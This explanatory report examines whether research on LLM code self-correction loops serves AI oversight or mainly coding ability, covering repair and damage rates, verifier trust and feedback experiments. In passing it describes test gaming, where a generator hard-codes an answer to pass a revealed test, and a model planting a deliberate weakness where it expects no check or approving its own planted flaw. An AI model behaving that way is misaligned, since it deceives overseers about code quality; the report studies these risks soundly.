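# Whether research on code self-correction advances AI safety or mainly coding ability

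## What a self-correction loop is and why it is called oversight

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs from a description in ordinary language. Their first drafts often contain mistakes, so developers commonly put a model in a self-correction loop, in which it writes code, receives or produces feedback on that code, and rewrites it. Coding agents, models that can edit files and run commands, routinely work this way.

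Some researchers treat self-correction loops as a form of oversight, a way for people to keep checking AI systems whose work they can no longer adequately review themselves. Others see the loops as a useful and profitable way to produce better programs, with no special bearing on safety. The disagreement matters to anyone who must decide whether to trust AI-written code that no person has read closely.

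### The steps of the loop

A self-correction loop begins with a task, usually a written description of what the program should do, sometimes with a few sample inputs and outputs. The model writes a draft, and in this role it is called the generator. After the draft receives feedback, the generator is given the task, the draft and the feedback, and writes a revision. This repeats until a stopping rule is met.

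Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set the procedure down as a short algorithm. Write x for the task, M for the model, y for a draft and f for feedback, with a number for the round:

```
y0     = M(write prompt, x)
f_t    = M(feedback prompt, x, y_t)
y_t+1  = M(revise prompt, x, y0, f0, ..., y_t, f_t)
```

The same model, M, performs every step. Earlier drafts and comments stay in the prompt so that M can avoid repeating mistakes. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal that no further change is needed.

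That stopping rule matters a lot. If a loop halts because "the code is correct", the reasons for trusting the code are only as good as the reasons for halting.

Feedback can come from three sources. In intrinsic critique, the model criticises its own draft without using tests, tools or correct answers. Execution feedback comes from running the program and includes failed tests, error messages and wrong outputs. A second model or a person can also review the code. A model that states in words what is wrong with code is called a critic, whether or not it wrote the code.

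Real systems mix these sources of feedback. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fixes a reported bug by writing a patch, running the project's tests, reading the error messages, criticising its own patch and revising it. The paper also identifies a characteristic weakness of each source. Self-critique is circular, because the critic shares the generator's blind spots. Tool output can be accurate and still lead the model to the wrong cause. A panel of models adds little when its members share biases.

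The "self" in self-correction is used loosely. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as self-improving even if it uses outside critics and verifiers, as long as the loop runs without continuous human supervision.

### A worked example

Suppose the task is to return the median of a list of numbers. The generator writes this:

```
def median(xs):
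    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the middle element, which is correct for lists of odd length. For lists of even length, the median is by convention the average of the two middle elements. The function should therefore return 2.5 for 1, 2, 3, 4, but it returns 3.

With no test, the model can only check its draft by rereading it. It may notice the even-length case, find nothing wrong because the code looks like a median function, or change something that was already correct. Madaan and colleagues saw the second outcome in mathematics, where in 94% of instances ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good.

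If we add a test that the generator can see, requiring the median of 3, 1, 2 to be 2, the draft passes. A loop that stops when the tests pass then ends without any revisions, and the bug remains in code that has passed its test. Researchers deliberately reproduce this situation in benchmarks. MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with three tests each. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) put one of the three tests in the prompt and kept the other two for the final grading. They point out that the model still has to judge whether a program is right after it has passed the visible test.

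A hidden test, which the generator never sees, might require that the median of 4, 1, 3, 2 be 2.5. The draft fails it. At this point the code is no better than before, but the person who ran the test knows something new, namely that the program is wrong. If that person passes the failure back to the generator, a repair is easy:

```
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
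        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

Passing the failure back reveals the test to the generator, so the test can no longer serve as an independent check on the next draft. The generator could pass it by adding a line that returns 2.5 for that one list, leaving the fault in place. This is test gaming: satisfying a check without doing the task that the check stands for. Only a fresh test on another even-length list would distinguish this from a real repair. Both versions crash on an empty list, which none of these tests covers.

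Often nobody has written tests, so the generator writes its own. If it treats the median as always being the element at the middle position, it may well write a test that expects 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, and the faulty function will pass. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) reports how often a program that passed the model's own tests was wrong. The figure was 16.3% on the Python problems of MBPP and 1.4% on HumanEval, another set of short programming problems. Passing the tests was therefore a fairly reliable signal on HumanEval and a poor one on MBPP, but nothing inside the loop would have revealed the difference.

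These cases depend on the idea of a trusted verifier. A verifier, in the broad sense, is anything that returns a verdict on code, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a model or a person. It is trusted if its verdict does not depend on the generator being right or honest. A test for a median function qualifies if it was written by someone who knows what a median is, but not if it was written by the confused generator. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses the word more strictly, reserving "verifier" for evaluators with soundness guarantees and calling learned or prompted evaluators without them "judges". A trusted verifier can still have incomplete coverage, as with the odd-length test, which was independent of the generator but missed the bug.

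### Where the loop came from

Three papers from the spring of 2023 gave the loop the form it still has, and all three aimed at better output. The models they used are now obsolete. Self-Refine tested the loop on seven tasks, from dialogue to code. With GPT-4, the share of slow programs that the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, while accuracy on mathematics problems barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%. Reflexion split the work among an actor that writes, an evaluator that scores and a third component that turns a failure into a written lesson for the next attempt. It solved 91% of HumanEval, against 80% for GPT-4 in a single attempt, but on MBPP in Python it did slightly worse than plain GPT-4 (77.1% against 80.1%), which Shinn and colleagues attribute to faulty tests written by the model. Self-Debug had the model explain its program line by line and combined the explanation with test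 results. GPT-4's score on MBPP rose from 72.8% to about 80% with test results and to about 76% without running the code.

Chen and colleagues present Self-Debug as a way to raise coding performance and cut the number of samples needed. Shinn and colleagues mention safety only briefly in the Reflexion paper. They warn that more capable agents amplify the harm from misuse, and suggest that people could monitor an agent's written reflections to check its intent before it uses a tool. A year earlier, a separate line of work had begun with the aim of helping human evaluators. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques that help people find flaws in a text. Their larger models could also use those critiques to improve their own answers. The two lines of work therefore overlapped almost from the start, because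 the same critique can help a person evaluate an answer or a model revise it.

### The case for calling it oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge well unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) gives the standard formulation, which is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Usage has since drifted, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) defines the term as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, which need not involve a person. A self-correction loop with a small model as reviewer easily meets the newer definition, but it meets the older one only if it leaves a human better able to judge the work.

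The argument for calling self-correction oversight begins with the amount of code that needs review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained reviewer model that reads every proposed code change at OpenAI. By October 2025, the model was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. According to a company essay that Chen, Wang and Qu cite, Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026. No organisation can hire enough careful readers for that much code. Difficult code is even harder to oversee, because a person who could not have written a program may not see what is wrong with it.

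If human attention stays roughly fixed while code becomes more plentiful and harder to check, either people accept unchecked code or machines do part of the checking. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz defines the goal as keeping the human ability to verify code growing as fast as the AI ability to produce it. Her greater worry is that people will produce so much code that they stop understanding what is happening and miss subtle failures. On this view, people need research that makes models better at finding faults in code to stay in control, and would need it even if it had no commercial value.

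Sources disagree about how far scalable oversight has been put into practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code. Trębacz describes her deployed reviewer as scalable oversight in practice. The two accounts are compatible only if automated code review falls short of being a scalable oversight protocol, which is close to the question this report addresses.

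### The case for calling it a coding improvement

The opposing argument is that the research should be judged by what the loop produces. If more programs pass their tests as a result, the research has improved coding, whatever the motive behind it. A company with no interest in safety would pay for the same result. In this debate, "capabilities" means what a model can do in general, as distinct from whether it does what its overseers want, and writing a correct median function is plainly a capability.

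*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) records a more ambitious version, which treats scalable oversight as "late-stage capabilities" work. Developers improve models with feedback, and once models surpass the people who supply it, progress stalls unless someone finds a source of superhuman feedback. Methods that provide this feedback remove an obstacle to building stronger systems, whatever else they do. A sceptic can add that as programs improve, people are tempted to merge more of them and read fewer, which widens the gap that oversight was supposed to close.

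Ren and colleagues list this argument among intuitive arguments that they consider unreliable, along with the opposing one that without scalable oversight nobody could tell whether a superhuman system was writing subtly malicious code. They want differential progress, meaning progress that improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and they want it measured because developers can otherwise present a capability gain as a safety gain (safetywashing).

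The disagreement is partly about definitions. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a few worked examples, can make it perform well. They call it misaligned on the task if it is capable but still performs poorly when simply asked. By this definition, a model that writes a correct median function after seeing two examples, but a faulty one otherwise, is misaligned on that task, and a loop that removes the fault makes it better aligned. Most programmers would say the model had become better at coding. Bowman and colleagues accept this overlap and say that scalable oversight techniques aim to improve a model's capability and, especially, its alignment.

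In the median example, a loop can repair the function while the person responsible learns nothing about whether to trust it. A hidden test can expose the fault even if nothing is repaired. Calling the loop oversight requires evidence that it gives people better grounds for their decisions, which a higher pass rate alone does not provide.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Much of the remaining confusion comes from the word "safe", which writers on AI-generated code use for three different properties.

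Code can be safe in the sense of being correct, meaning that it does what its specification requires. The first median function is incorrect. Tests and proofs check correctness directly, and the code experiments of 2023 measured it along with speed and readability.

"Safe" code can mean secure code, which an attacker cannot misuse. A program that computes a median might read the user's numbers with Python's `eval` function, which executes whatever text it is given. The program would return the right answer for every list of numbers, but it would also let a stranger run commands on the machine. Ordinary tests would miss this flaw because they don't include malicious input.

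"Safe" can also describe the model that generates the code, meaning that it does not work against its overseers. This depends on how the model behaves, and we can't judge it from a single program, because an honest model can write the faulty median function by mistake, and a model working against its overseers can write flawless code for months and plant one deliberate weakness where it expects no check.

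Trębacz and colleagues group all three together when they warn of severe bugs and vulnerabilities introduced "accidentally or intentionally". This makes sense for someone running a code reviewer, since a reviewer should catch a dangerous flaw whatever its origin. It is risky when interpreting evidence, because honest mistakes occur where the task is hard, while a saboteur would place a flaw where the checking is weak. A reviewer's success rate on honest mistakes therefore carries over to sabotage only if its checks reach the places a saboteur would choose.

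## When a model criticises its own code without outside help

In intrinsic critique, a model rereads its own code without outside feedback, which takes at most a few extra calls to the same model. Whether the code improves depends on how often the model fixes incorrect programs and how often it breaks correct ones, and a pass rate doesn't show either.

### When revision helps

Suppose a share p of first drafts is correct. Let r be the repair rate, the share of wrong drafts that become right after revision, and let c be the damage rate, the share of right drafts that become wrong. The correct programs after revision are the right drafts that survived plus the wrong drafts that the model repaired:

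```
new accuracy = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)r
change       = (1 − p)r − pc
```

Revision helps only if (1 − p)r exceeds pc, which is the same as saying that r/c must exceed p/(1 − p).

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 80% are right (p = 0.8). When it reviews them, it repairs 20% of the wrong ones (r = 0.2) and breaks 6% of the right ones (c = 0.06). It therefore repairs 40 programs and breaks 48, so accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.792. The model is more than three times as likely to repair a wrong program as to break a right one, but it would have to be four times as likely to keep accuracy at 0.8. At p = 0.95 the required ratio is 19, because there are nineteen right programs for every wrong one. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that at 0.95 even a model that repaired every wrong answer would become less accurate if it broke more than one in nineteen of the right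 ones.

By the same formula, if the loop runs for many rounds and the two rates stay constant, accuracy settles at r/(r + c), wherever it started. In the example, each further round lowers accuracy towards 0.769. Real rates change from round to round, but *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar levelling-off, with accuracy rarely continuing to climb after the first one or two rounds. It then oscillates, as a model fixes one mistake and later introduces another.

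### The negative results of 2023 and 2024

The best-known challenge to the early enthusiasm for self-correction is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), by Huang, Chen and colleagues. They had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on GSM8K, but on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with plausible wrong options, it dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the review prompt on two other models, and all three lowered accuracy.

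Earlier papers had reported gains on these same benchmarks, and Huang and colleagues traced the difference to the stopping rule. The earlier experimenters had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising as soon as the two matched. Under that rule, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. The rule sets c, as defined above, to zero because no right answer is sent back for revision, so any repair raises the score. It also requires the correct answers, and someone who already has them has little need of the model.

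Reitich has since worked out what the published totals imply. When the correct answers controlled the loop, the number of right answers rose from 191 to 195, so GPT-4 must have repaired exactly four. Without the correct answers, the number fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 could have broken 8 right answers and repaired none, broken 17 and repaired all 9 wrong ones, or done anything in between. The most cited negative result is therefore compatible with any repair rate from 0 to 100%.

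Weak first prompts inflated some of the other gains. Self-Refine reported a rise from 44% to 67% on writing text that includes all the words in a given list. When Huang and colleagues stated the full requirement in the first prompt, first drafts scored 81.8%, and the same self-correction procedure then lowered the score to 75.1%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, extended both complaints to the wider literature. They called for experiments that start from the best first draft the system can produce and never use the correct answers. By that standard, they found no major work up to May 2024 in which a model improved its answers on general tasks when prompted to give itself feedback. They attributed this to the quality of the feedback, because models revised well when given reliable criticism but could rarely produce it themselves.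 The exceptions were tasks with parts that are easy to check separately, such as listing politicians born in New York.

Their survey also cites negative results for code. Self-Debug, however, raised accuracy on MBPP from 72.8% to about 76% without running the code. This was a much easier test than the one GPT-4 faced on GSM8K. At a starting accuracy of 72.8%, the repair rate has to exceed only 2.7 times the damage rate for accuracy to rise, compared with about 21 times for GPT-4 on GSM8K.

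### What the newer studies measured

By 2026 researchers had begun to report the errors a model fixes separately from the errors it introduces. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models make a second pass over their answers to GSM8K, yes-or-no reading questions and causal inference problems. Accuracy fell in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks where they expected a second look to help, and found gains on every benchmark when they averaged over five models.

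The two studies look contradictory until one computes the rates. The table does this for five cases, using the published counts and shares.

| Source | Model and task | First accuracy | Repair rate r | Damage rate c | r/c | r/c needed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| Zhang | Llama-3.1-70B, reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |
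| Zhang | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school mathematics | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | no damage | 3.1 | +18 |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often as the larger one. Its score still rose by 25 points because it had so few right answers to begin with, while the larger model's score fell.

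Claude Haiku 4.5's results varied greatly by task. The logical formulas come from the satisfiability problem, in which a solver must find true-or-false values that make a whole formula true. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking a proposed solution only takes substitution, and the model changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, where it had no such procedure, it changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easily answers to the sub-tasks of one reasoning benchmark can be verified, and the ratings correlated with the gain from self-correction (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

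They did not test code generation, and code probably falls between these cases. Tracing the faulty median function by hand on the list 1, 2, 3, 4 is as mechanical as substituting into a formula. But the model has no instruction in the task to try a list of even length, and a program has to be right on every input, including ones nobody thought of.

The wording of the instruction to revise also affects how often revision repairs or damages an answer. Zhang compared five wordings on the reading questions while holding the first answers fixed. Every wording lowered average accuracy. A neutral one lowered it least, and more forceful invitations to change the answer increased damage more than repairs. Zhang also trained classifiers to decide, from features of the first answer, whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%,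 while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal inference, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory.

The mistakes that better models still make may also be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors after three rounds, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected only 20%. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and the rest came from setting the problem up wrongly or from faulty logic. If this pattern holds generally, r falls as p rises, which is when the formula requires a higher ratio.

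*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) put people and models through the same two-pass procedure. On multiple-choice mathematics, people improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average, while none of the five models' scores changed by more than about 1.5 points. For four of the five, revising an answer did no better than generating a new one. Tao and colleagues argue that without external information, a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by rereading its own answer. This seems too strong as a general claim, because the human participants also received no external information and still improved, as did the models that Stav and colleagues tested on logical formulas. More work on a problem can reveal what its statement already implies, so the result is better read as a finding about these models and tasks.

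### Models that check themselves while thinking

Most of the models in the older experiments answered almost at once. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, often check and retract their own steps. This could have made the negative results obsolete.

Asking a model to critique and revise its finished answer still gives mixed results. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, Self-Refine, on five kinds of puzzle and mathematics problem. Average accuracy fell from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 73% to 70% for OpenAI's o3-mini. On a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24, DeepSeek-R1 replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38% of all cases. Accuracy rose to 72% and 78% respectively when the models first restated the task's variables and constraints and then solved it again, so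 the decline under Self-Refine was partly due to the form of the critique.

Elsewhere the effects are mostly small. Tao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 rose from 94.8% to 95.3% on their mathematics questions, and they report that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 fit the general pattern. In Zhang's data, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers to school mathematics questions and changed 31 right answers to wrong ones, although about half of its first attempts hit a length limit before the reasoning was complete. Stav and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 80.9% to 82.3% on open-ended reasoning problems. It corrected only about 9% of its wrong answers and changed about 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

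Small reasoning models improved little even with help. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters the correct answer to each question they had missed, then had them write themselves a hint that did not reveal the answer. With the hint, accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and reasoning models gained no more than the others.

None of these experiments isolates the checking that happens inside the chain of thought. A mistake that the model catches there never reaches the first answer, so the formula already counts the catch in p. Such checks may be a large part of why p is now so high. Part of the older finding still holds, in that another pass over finished work with no new information often adds little and sometimes does harm. This is narrower than the title of the 2023 paper. The gains on logical formulas contradict the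 broad claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning, and training can produce self-correction that prompting alone does not.

A check inside the chain of thought improves the average program, but it doesn't give an overseer a separate verdict on any particular program.

### Correct code that reviewers reject

When criticism makes code worse, it is usually because the critic found fault with correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often models make this mistake. They collected more than 700 programming tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a small set of classic algorithms, and paired each task with one correct and one buggy program. Five models then judged whether each program met its description, without running any code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the most elaborate added a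 request for a corrected program.

GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs and 35.9% of the correct MBPP programs with the plain prompt, and 73.2% and 87.9% with the most elaborate one. It also accepted almost no buggy code with the elaborate prompt, so the longer prompt made it stricter overall but no better at telling correct programs from buggy ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted the same way but less, rejecting 36.0% of correct HumanEval programs, up from 26.2%. But asking Mistral Small 3.1 for an explanation made it more lenient on HumanEval, where it rejected fewer correct programs and accepted more buggy ones.

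Most of the reasons given for these rejections concerned the program's behaviour, and few concerned its style. Nearly half were alleged flaws in the logic, often without an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% were based on requirements that the task had never stated. Even when a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its explanation often misidentified the bug. With the most elaborate prompt, GPT-4o described the visible symptom correctly in at least 94% of such cases but named the right type of bug in only 58% to 71%, depending on the benchmark.

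A false alarm harms the code only if the rewrite breaks it. Reitich measured how often this happens, using 357 MBPP programs that had passed their tests. A revising model broke 28 of them, or 7.8%. When the prompt also contained supporting material from another model, it broke 100, or 28%. If 80% of programs start out correct (p = 0.8), a model that breaks 7.8% of them must repair more than 31% of the wrong ones to break even. A model that breaks 28% cannot break even, even if it repairs every wrong program. Even a harmless rewrite takes time, and unnecessary rewrites may happen often. *ExeCRE* (2026) reports that two existing self-correction methods for code, TextGrad and ConTested, gave misleading feedback about already correct programs on a large number of problems.

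Models can be too lenient as well as too strict. In the Self-Refine experiments, ChatGPT approved nearly all of its own mathematics. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) compared a model's audits of code with a rule-based checker. The model was too lenient in 29 disagreements and too strict in 11. The sample is small, but it is enough to rule out a simple fix such as discounting every complaint.

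### The generation–verification gap

A model that cannot revise its code safely might still be able to choose among several drafts. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a quantity that measures how much such a choice can achieve. Let f be the generator, g the verifier and J(f) the average quality of the generator's answers. The verifier scores a batch of answers, and the scores determine how much weight each answer gets. In the simplest version, answers above a threshold stay and the rest go. The generation–verification gap is the resulting improvement:

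```
gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)
```

When the same model plays both parts, the gap measures how far its own judgement can lift its own output.

A verifier that approves right and wrong answers at the same rate leaves the average unchanged, so the gap is zero however many drafts the generator writes. If developers train the model on the answers it approved, its new average should match that of the filtered answers, within some error from imperfect training. A round of self-judgement therefore cannot improve the model by more than the gap plus that error. This limit applies to selecting answers and training on them. Rewriting can in principle exceed it, because a rewrite may produce a program that was not in the batch.

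Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers to each question from models from 2024 and earlier. On trivia questions it stayed below one percentage point, presumably because a model that does not know a fact cannot recognise it. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking is much easier than solving, most models still had a negligible gap. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17 points from filtering, while the 7-billion version gained nothing. A check that is easy in principle therefore helps only a model that can carry it out. Song and colleagues also repeated the cycle of filtering and training on GSM8K, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

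Varying the generator and verifier separately showed that the gap grew with a more capable verifier and shrank with a more capable generator, whose errors are harder to detect. Improvements in writing code can therefore reduce how much a fixed reviewer adds.

### What an approval is worth

The same arithmetic tells an overseer how much to trust a model's approval. Let a be the share of right programs that the model approves and b the share of wrong programs that it approves. Among approved programs, the share that is correct is:

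```
pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)
```

For a verifier that outputs only yes or no, the difference between this figure and p is the generation–verification gap on a single task. An approval should raise the overseer's confidence by the same amount.

Suppose 80% of programs are correct before review. An approved program would then be correct 99% of the time at the rates Jin and Chen measured for GPT-4o on HumanEval with the plain prompt, 86% at those for Mistral Small 3.1 on QuixBugs, and 75% at those for Llama-3.1-8B on QuixBugs with the most elaborate prompt. In the last case, approval should slightly lower the overseer's confidence. QuixBugs is small and its percentages are rough, but the spread is too wide to guess where a given reviewer falls.

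A reviewer's overall accuracy is not enough to establish whether its reviews are useful. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that most models judged their own answers correctly 60–80% of the time but broke more answers than they fixed over repeated rounds. When 80% of programs are right, a reviewer that approves everything is also 80% accurate, even though its approval doesn't help distinguish right programs from wrong ones.

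There is reason to expect a model's approval of its own code to be weaker evidence that the code is correct than GPT-4o's figure suggests. The bugs in Jin and Chen's programs came from benchmark collections, but the bugs in a model's finished draft are ones it has already failed to notice. Having written the code may also bias the model's review. If a model approves 94% of its own work, as ChatGPT did with its mathematics, and 80% of all its work is right, an approval can raise the overseer's confidence from 80% to 85% at most, even if everything the model rejects is wrong.

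The overseer can measure a and b by having a trusted verifier grade a sample of programs the model recently wrote and comparing those grades with the model's verdicts. The measurements apply to that model, prompt and kind of task, and the results above give little reason to extend them to others. They also cover only unintentional mistakes, since a model could approve a flaw it had planted on purpose.

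## What tests and other outside checks contribute

A test suite gives a self-correction loop a verdict on each draft and details about any failure, such as the failing input and the expected output. The verdict determines when the loop stops and which draft it keeps, while the details may help the generator write a better draft. Most experiments have focused on the details, although anyone deciding whether to trust the finished program depends on the verdict.

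### Blind resampling as the baseline

When a model fixes a program after reading a failed test, it is tempting to credit the test message. But the model has also had another try. Models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed even if the model knows nothing about the failure. If each independent draft for a task has a chance q of being right, the chance that k drafts include at least one right one is:

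```
1 − (1 − q)^k
```

If each independent draft has a 30% chance of solving a task, at least one of five drafts will solve it 83% of the time. A repair loop that solves the same task 80% of the time in five attempts does slightly worse than writing five independent drafts.

The fair baseline is therefore blind resampling, which discards the failed program, generates a new one from the original task, and stops when a draft passes the tests, all on the same budget as the repair loop. Both methods use the pass/fail results, so a difference between them measures what the repair loop's extra information added. The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model repair its failures on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Repair with execution feedback raised the model's pass rate from 56.6% to 68.8%, while the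 same number of blind attempts raised it to 74.9%.

Counting attempts is fair only if they cost about the same. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, give a rule for methods with different costs. Suppose a method solves a task with probability p at cost c, and independent repeats are possible. On a large budget, the best plan is to repeat whichever method has the highest value of:

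```
−ln(1 − p) / c
```

Suppose a fresh attempt costs $1 and succeeds 10% of the time, while a repair loop costs $6 and succeeds 40% of the time. Six fresh attempts cost the same as one loop, and if they are independent, at least one succeeds 47% of the time.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) applied this baseline early on in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*. They divided repair into four stages: a model writes programs, the test suite runs on them, a model explains why each failed program failed, and a model rewrites the program using the explanation. They tested GPT-4 on APPS, a collection of coding interview and contest problems. Ten drafts with one repair each, up to 20 programs in all, had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 independent drafts. Two drafts with ten repairs each had only 0.97 times the pass rate of an equal number of independent drafts. Writing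 more first drafts helped more than repairing each one more times, probably because a larger set more often includes a program that is nearly right.

Failed tests showed that a program was wrong, but GPT-4 often could not work out why. Olausson and colleagues collected two explanations from programmers for each of 40 failed programs, using 16 programmers in all, and had GPT-4 do the rewriting. With GPT-4's own explanations, 33.3% of the rewrites passed, compared with 52.6% with the programmers' explanations. On contest-level problems, the figures were 3.7% and 14.7%. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. The programmers sometimes wrote that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. GPT-4 and these percentages are long obsolete, but human explanations are still the right baseline.

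### Placebos for feedback

Blind resampling shows whether feedback as a whole is worth the compute it uses, but not which part of the feedback helps. A typical repair prompt contains the failed program, the test results and an instruction to try again, and it is also longer than the original prompt. To separate these possible causes, researchers have borrowed the placebo from medicine, replacing the test results with text of the same form that carries no information about the failure. If the model does equally well with the placebo, the information in the test results was not what helped.

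İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, ran the most careful trial of this kind. It covered 290 cases in which a small model (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) had failed a task in all eight earlier attempts. In each case, the model then had four new attempts under each of five prompts. The "test facts" were up to six visible test cases failed by the program that had passed the most visible tests so far. The placebo replaced them with the same number of general reminders about meeting requirements. A task counted as solved if an attempt passed both the visible tests and a larger hidden set.

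| Added to the task description | Tasks with a program that passed the visible tests | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 42 | 26 |
| Failed program and test facts | 35 | 26 |
| Test facts only | 23 | 15 |
| Failed program and placebo | 15 | 11 |
| Failed program only | 13 | 8 |

The test facts beat the placebo. The models solved 22 tasks only when given the facts and 7 only when given the placebo. But the prompt with both the failed program and the facts only tied with blind resampling, because seeing their own failed code made these models much worse and the facts only offset that loss. The advantage over the placebo is also fragile. It reversed in a separate sample of 60 cases, and in follow-up experiments on programs that already passed some of the visible tests, failed code and execution traces did no better than placebos.

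Verma's trial, on models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, suggests why failed code does harm. A model shown its failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when it started afresh. Verma calls this anchoring. Real test output did no better, within the experiment's precision, than a bare notice that the program was wrong. That conflicts with İşcan's main result, though the trials used different tasks, since İşcan kept only those that a model had failed eight times. In both trials, feedback did not clearly beat a fresh start.

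A placebo can also show when feedback helps for some reason other than identifying what went wrong. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write programs for a simulated robot. After each failure, a lookup table supplied advice for that type of failure, such as an instruction to grasp the object before lifting it. Within five retries the model recovered from 85.3% of 252 failures, against 68.3% with blind resampling. Advice meant for other kinds of failure on the same task did just as well, as did one fixed piece of advice per task (both 86.1%). The model benefited from general knowledge of the task, which it could have had before its first attempt. On a task that required the robot to grip a nut by its rim, the stock advice to grasp objects at the centre lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

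### When no visible test fails

Feedback from a test requires a test that fails. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, measured how often failed programs meet that condition, using 488 of them from three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters. Jha tried to locate the fault in each program with a standard method, which gives a line a high score if failing tests run it and passing tests mostly do not:

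```
score = (failing tests that run the line)
        / √(all failing tests × all tests that run the line)
```

With the visible tests, this worked for only 44 programs (9.0%). The largest group, 212 programs, passed every visible test and failed only hidden ones.

The faulty median function shows two ways the method can fail. If the only visible test uses the list 3, 1, 2, the function passes, so the method has no failure to trace. If we add a failing test with four numbers, every test still runs both lines of the function body, so the two lines get the same score and the method cannot single out the faulty one. Jha found that making the hidden tests available for locating faults raised the number of usable programs to 177, and that such ties were then the main remaining obstacle.

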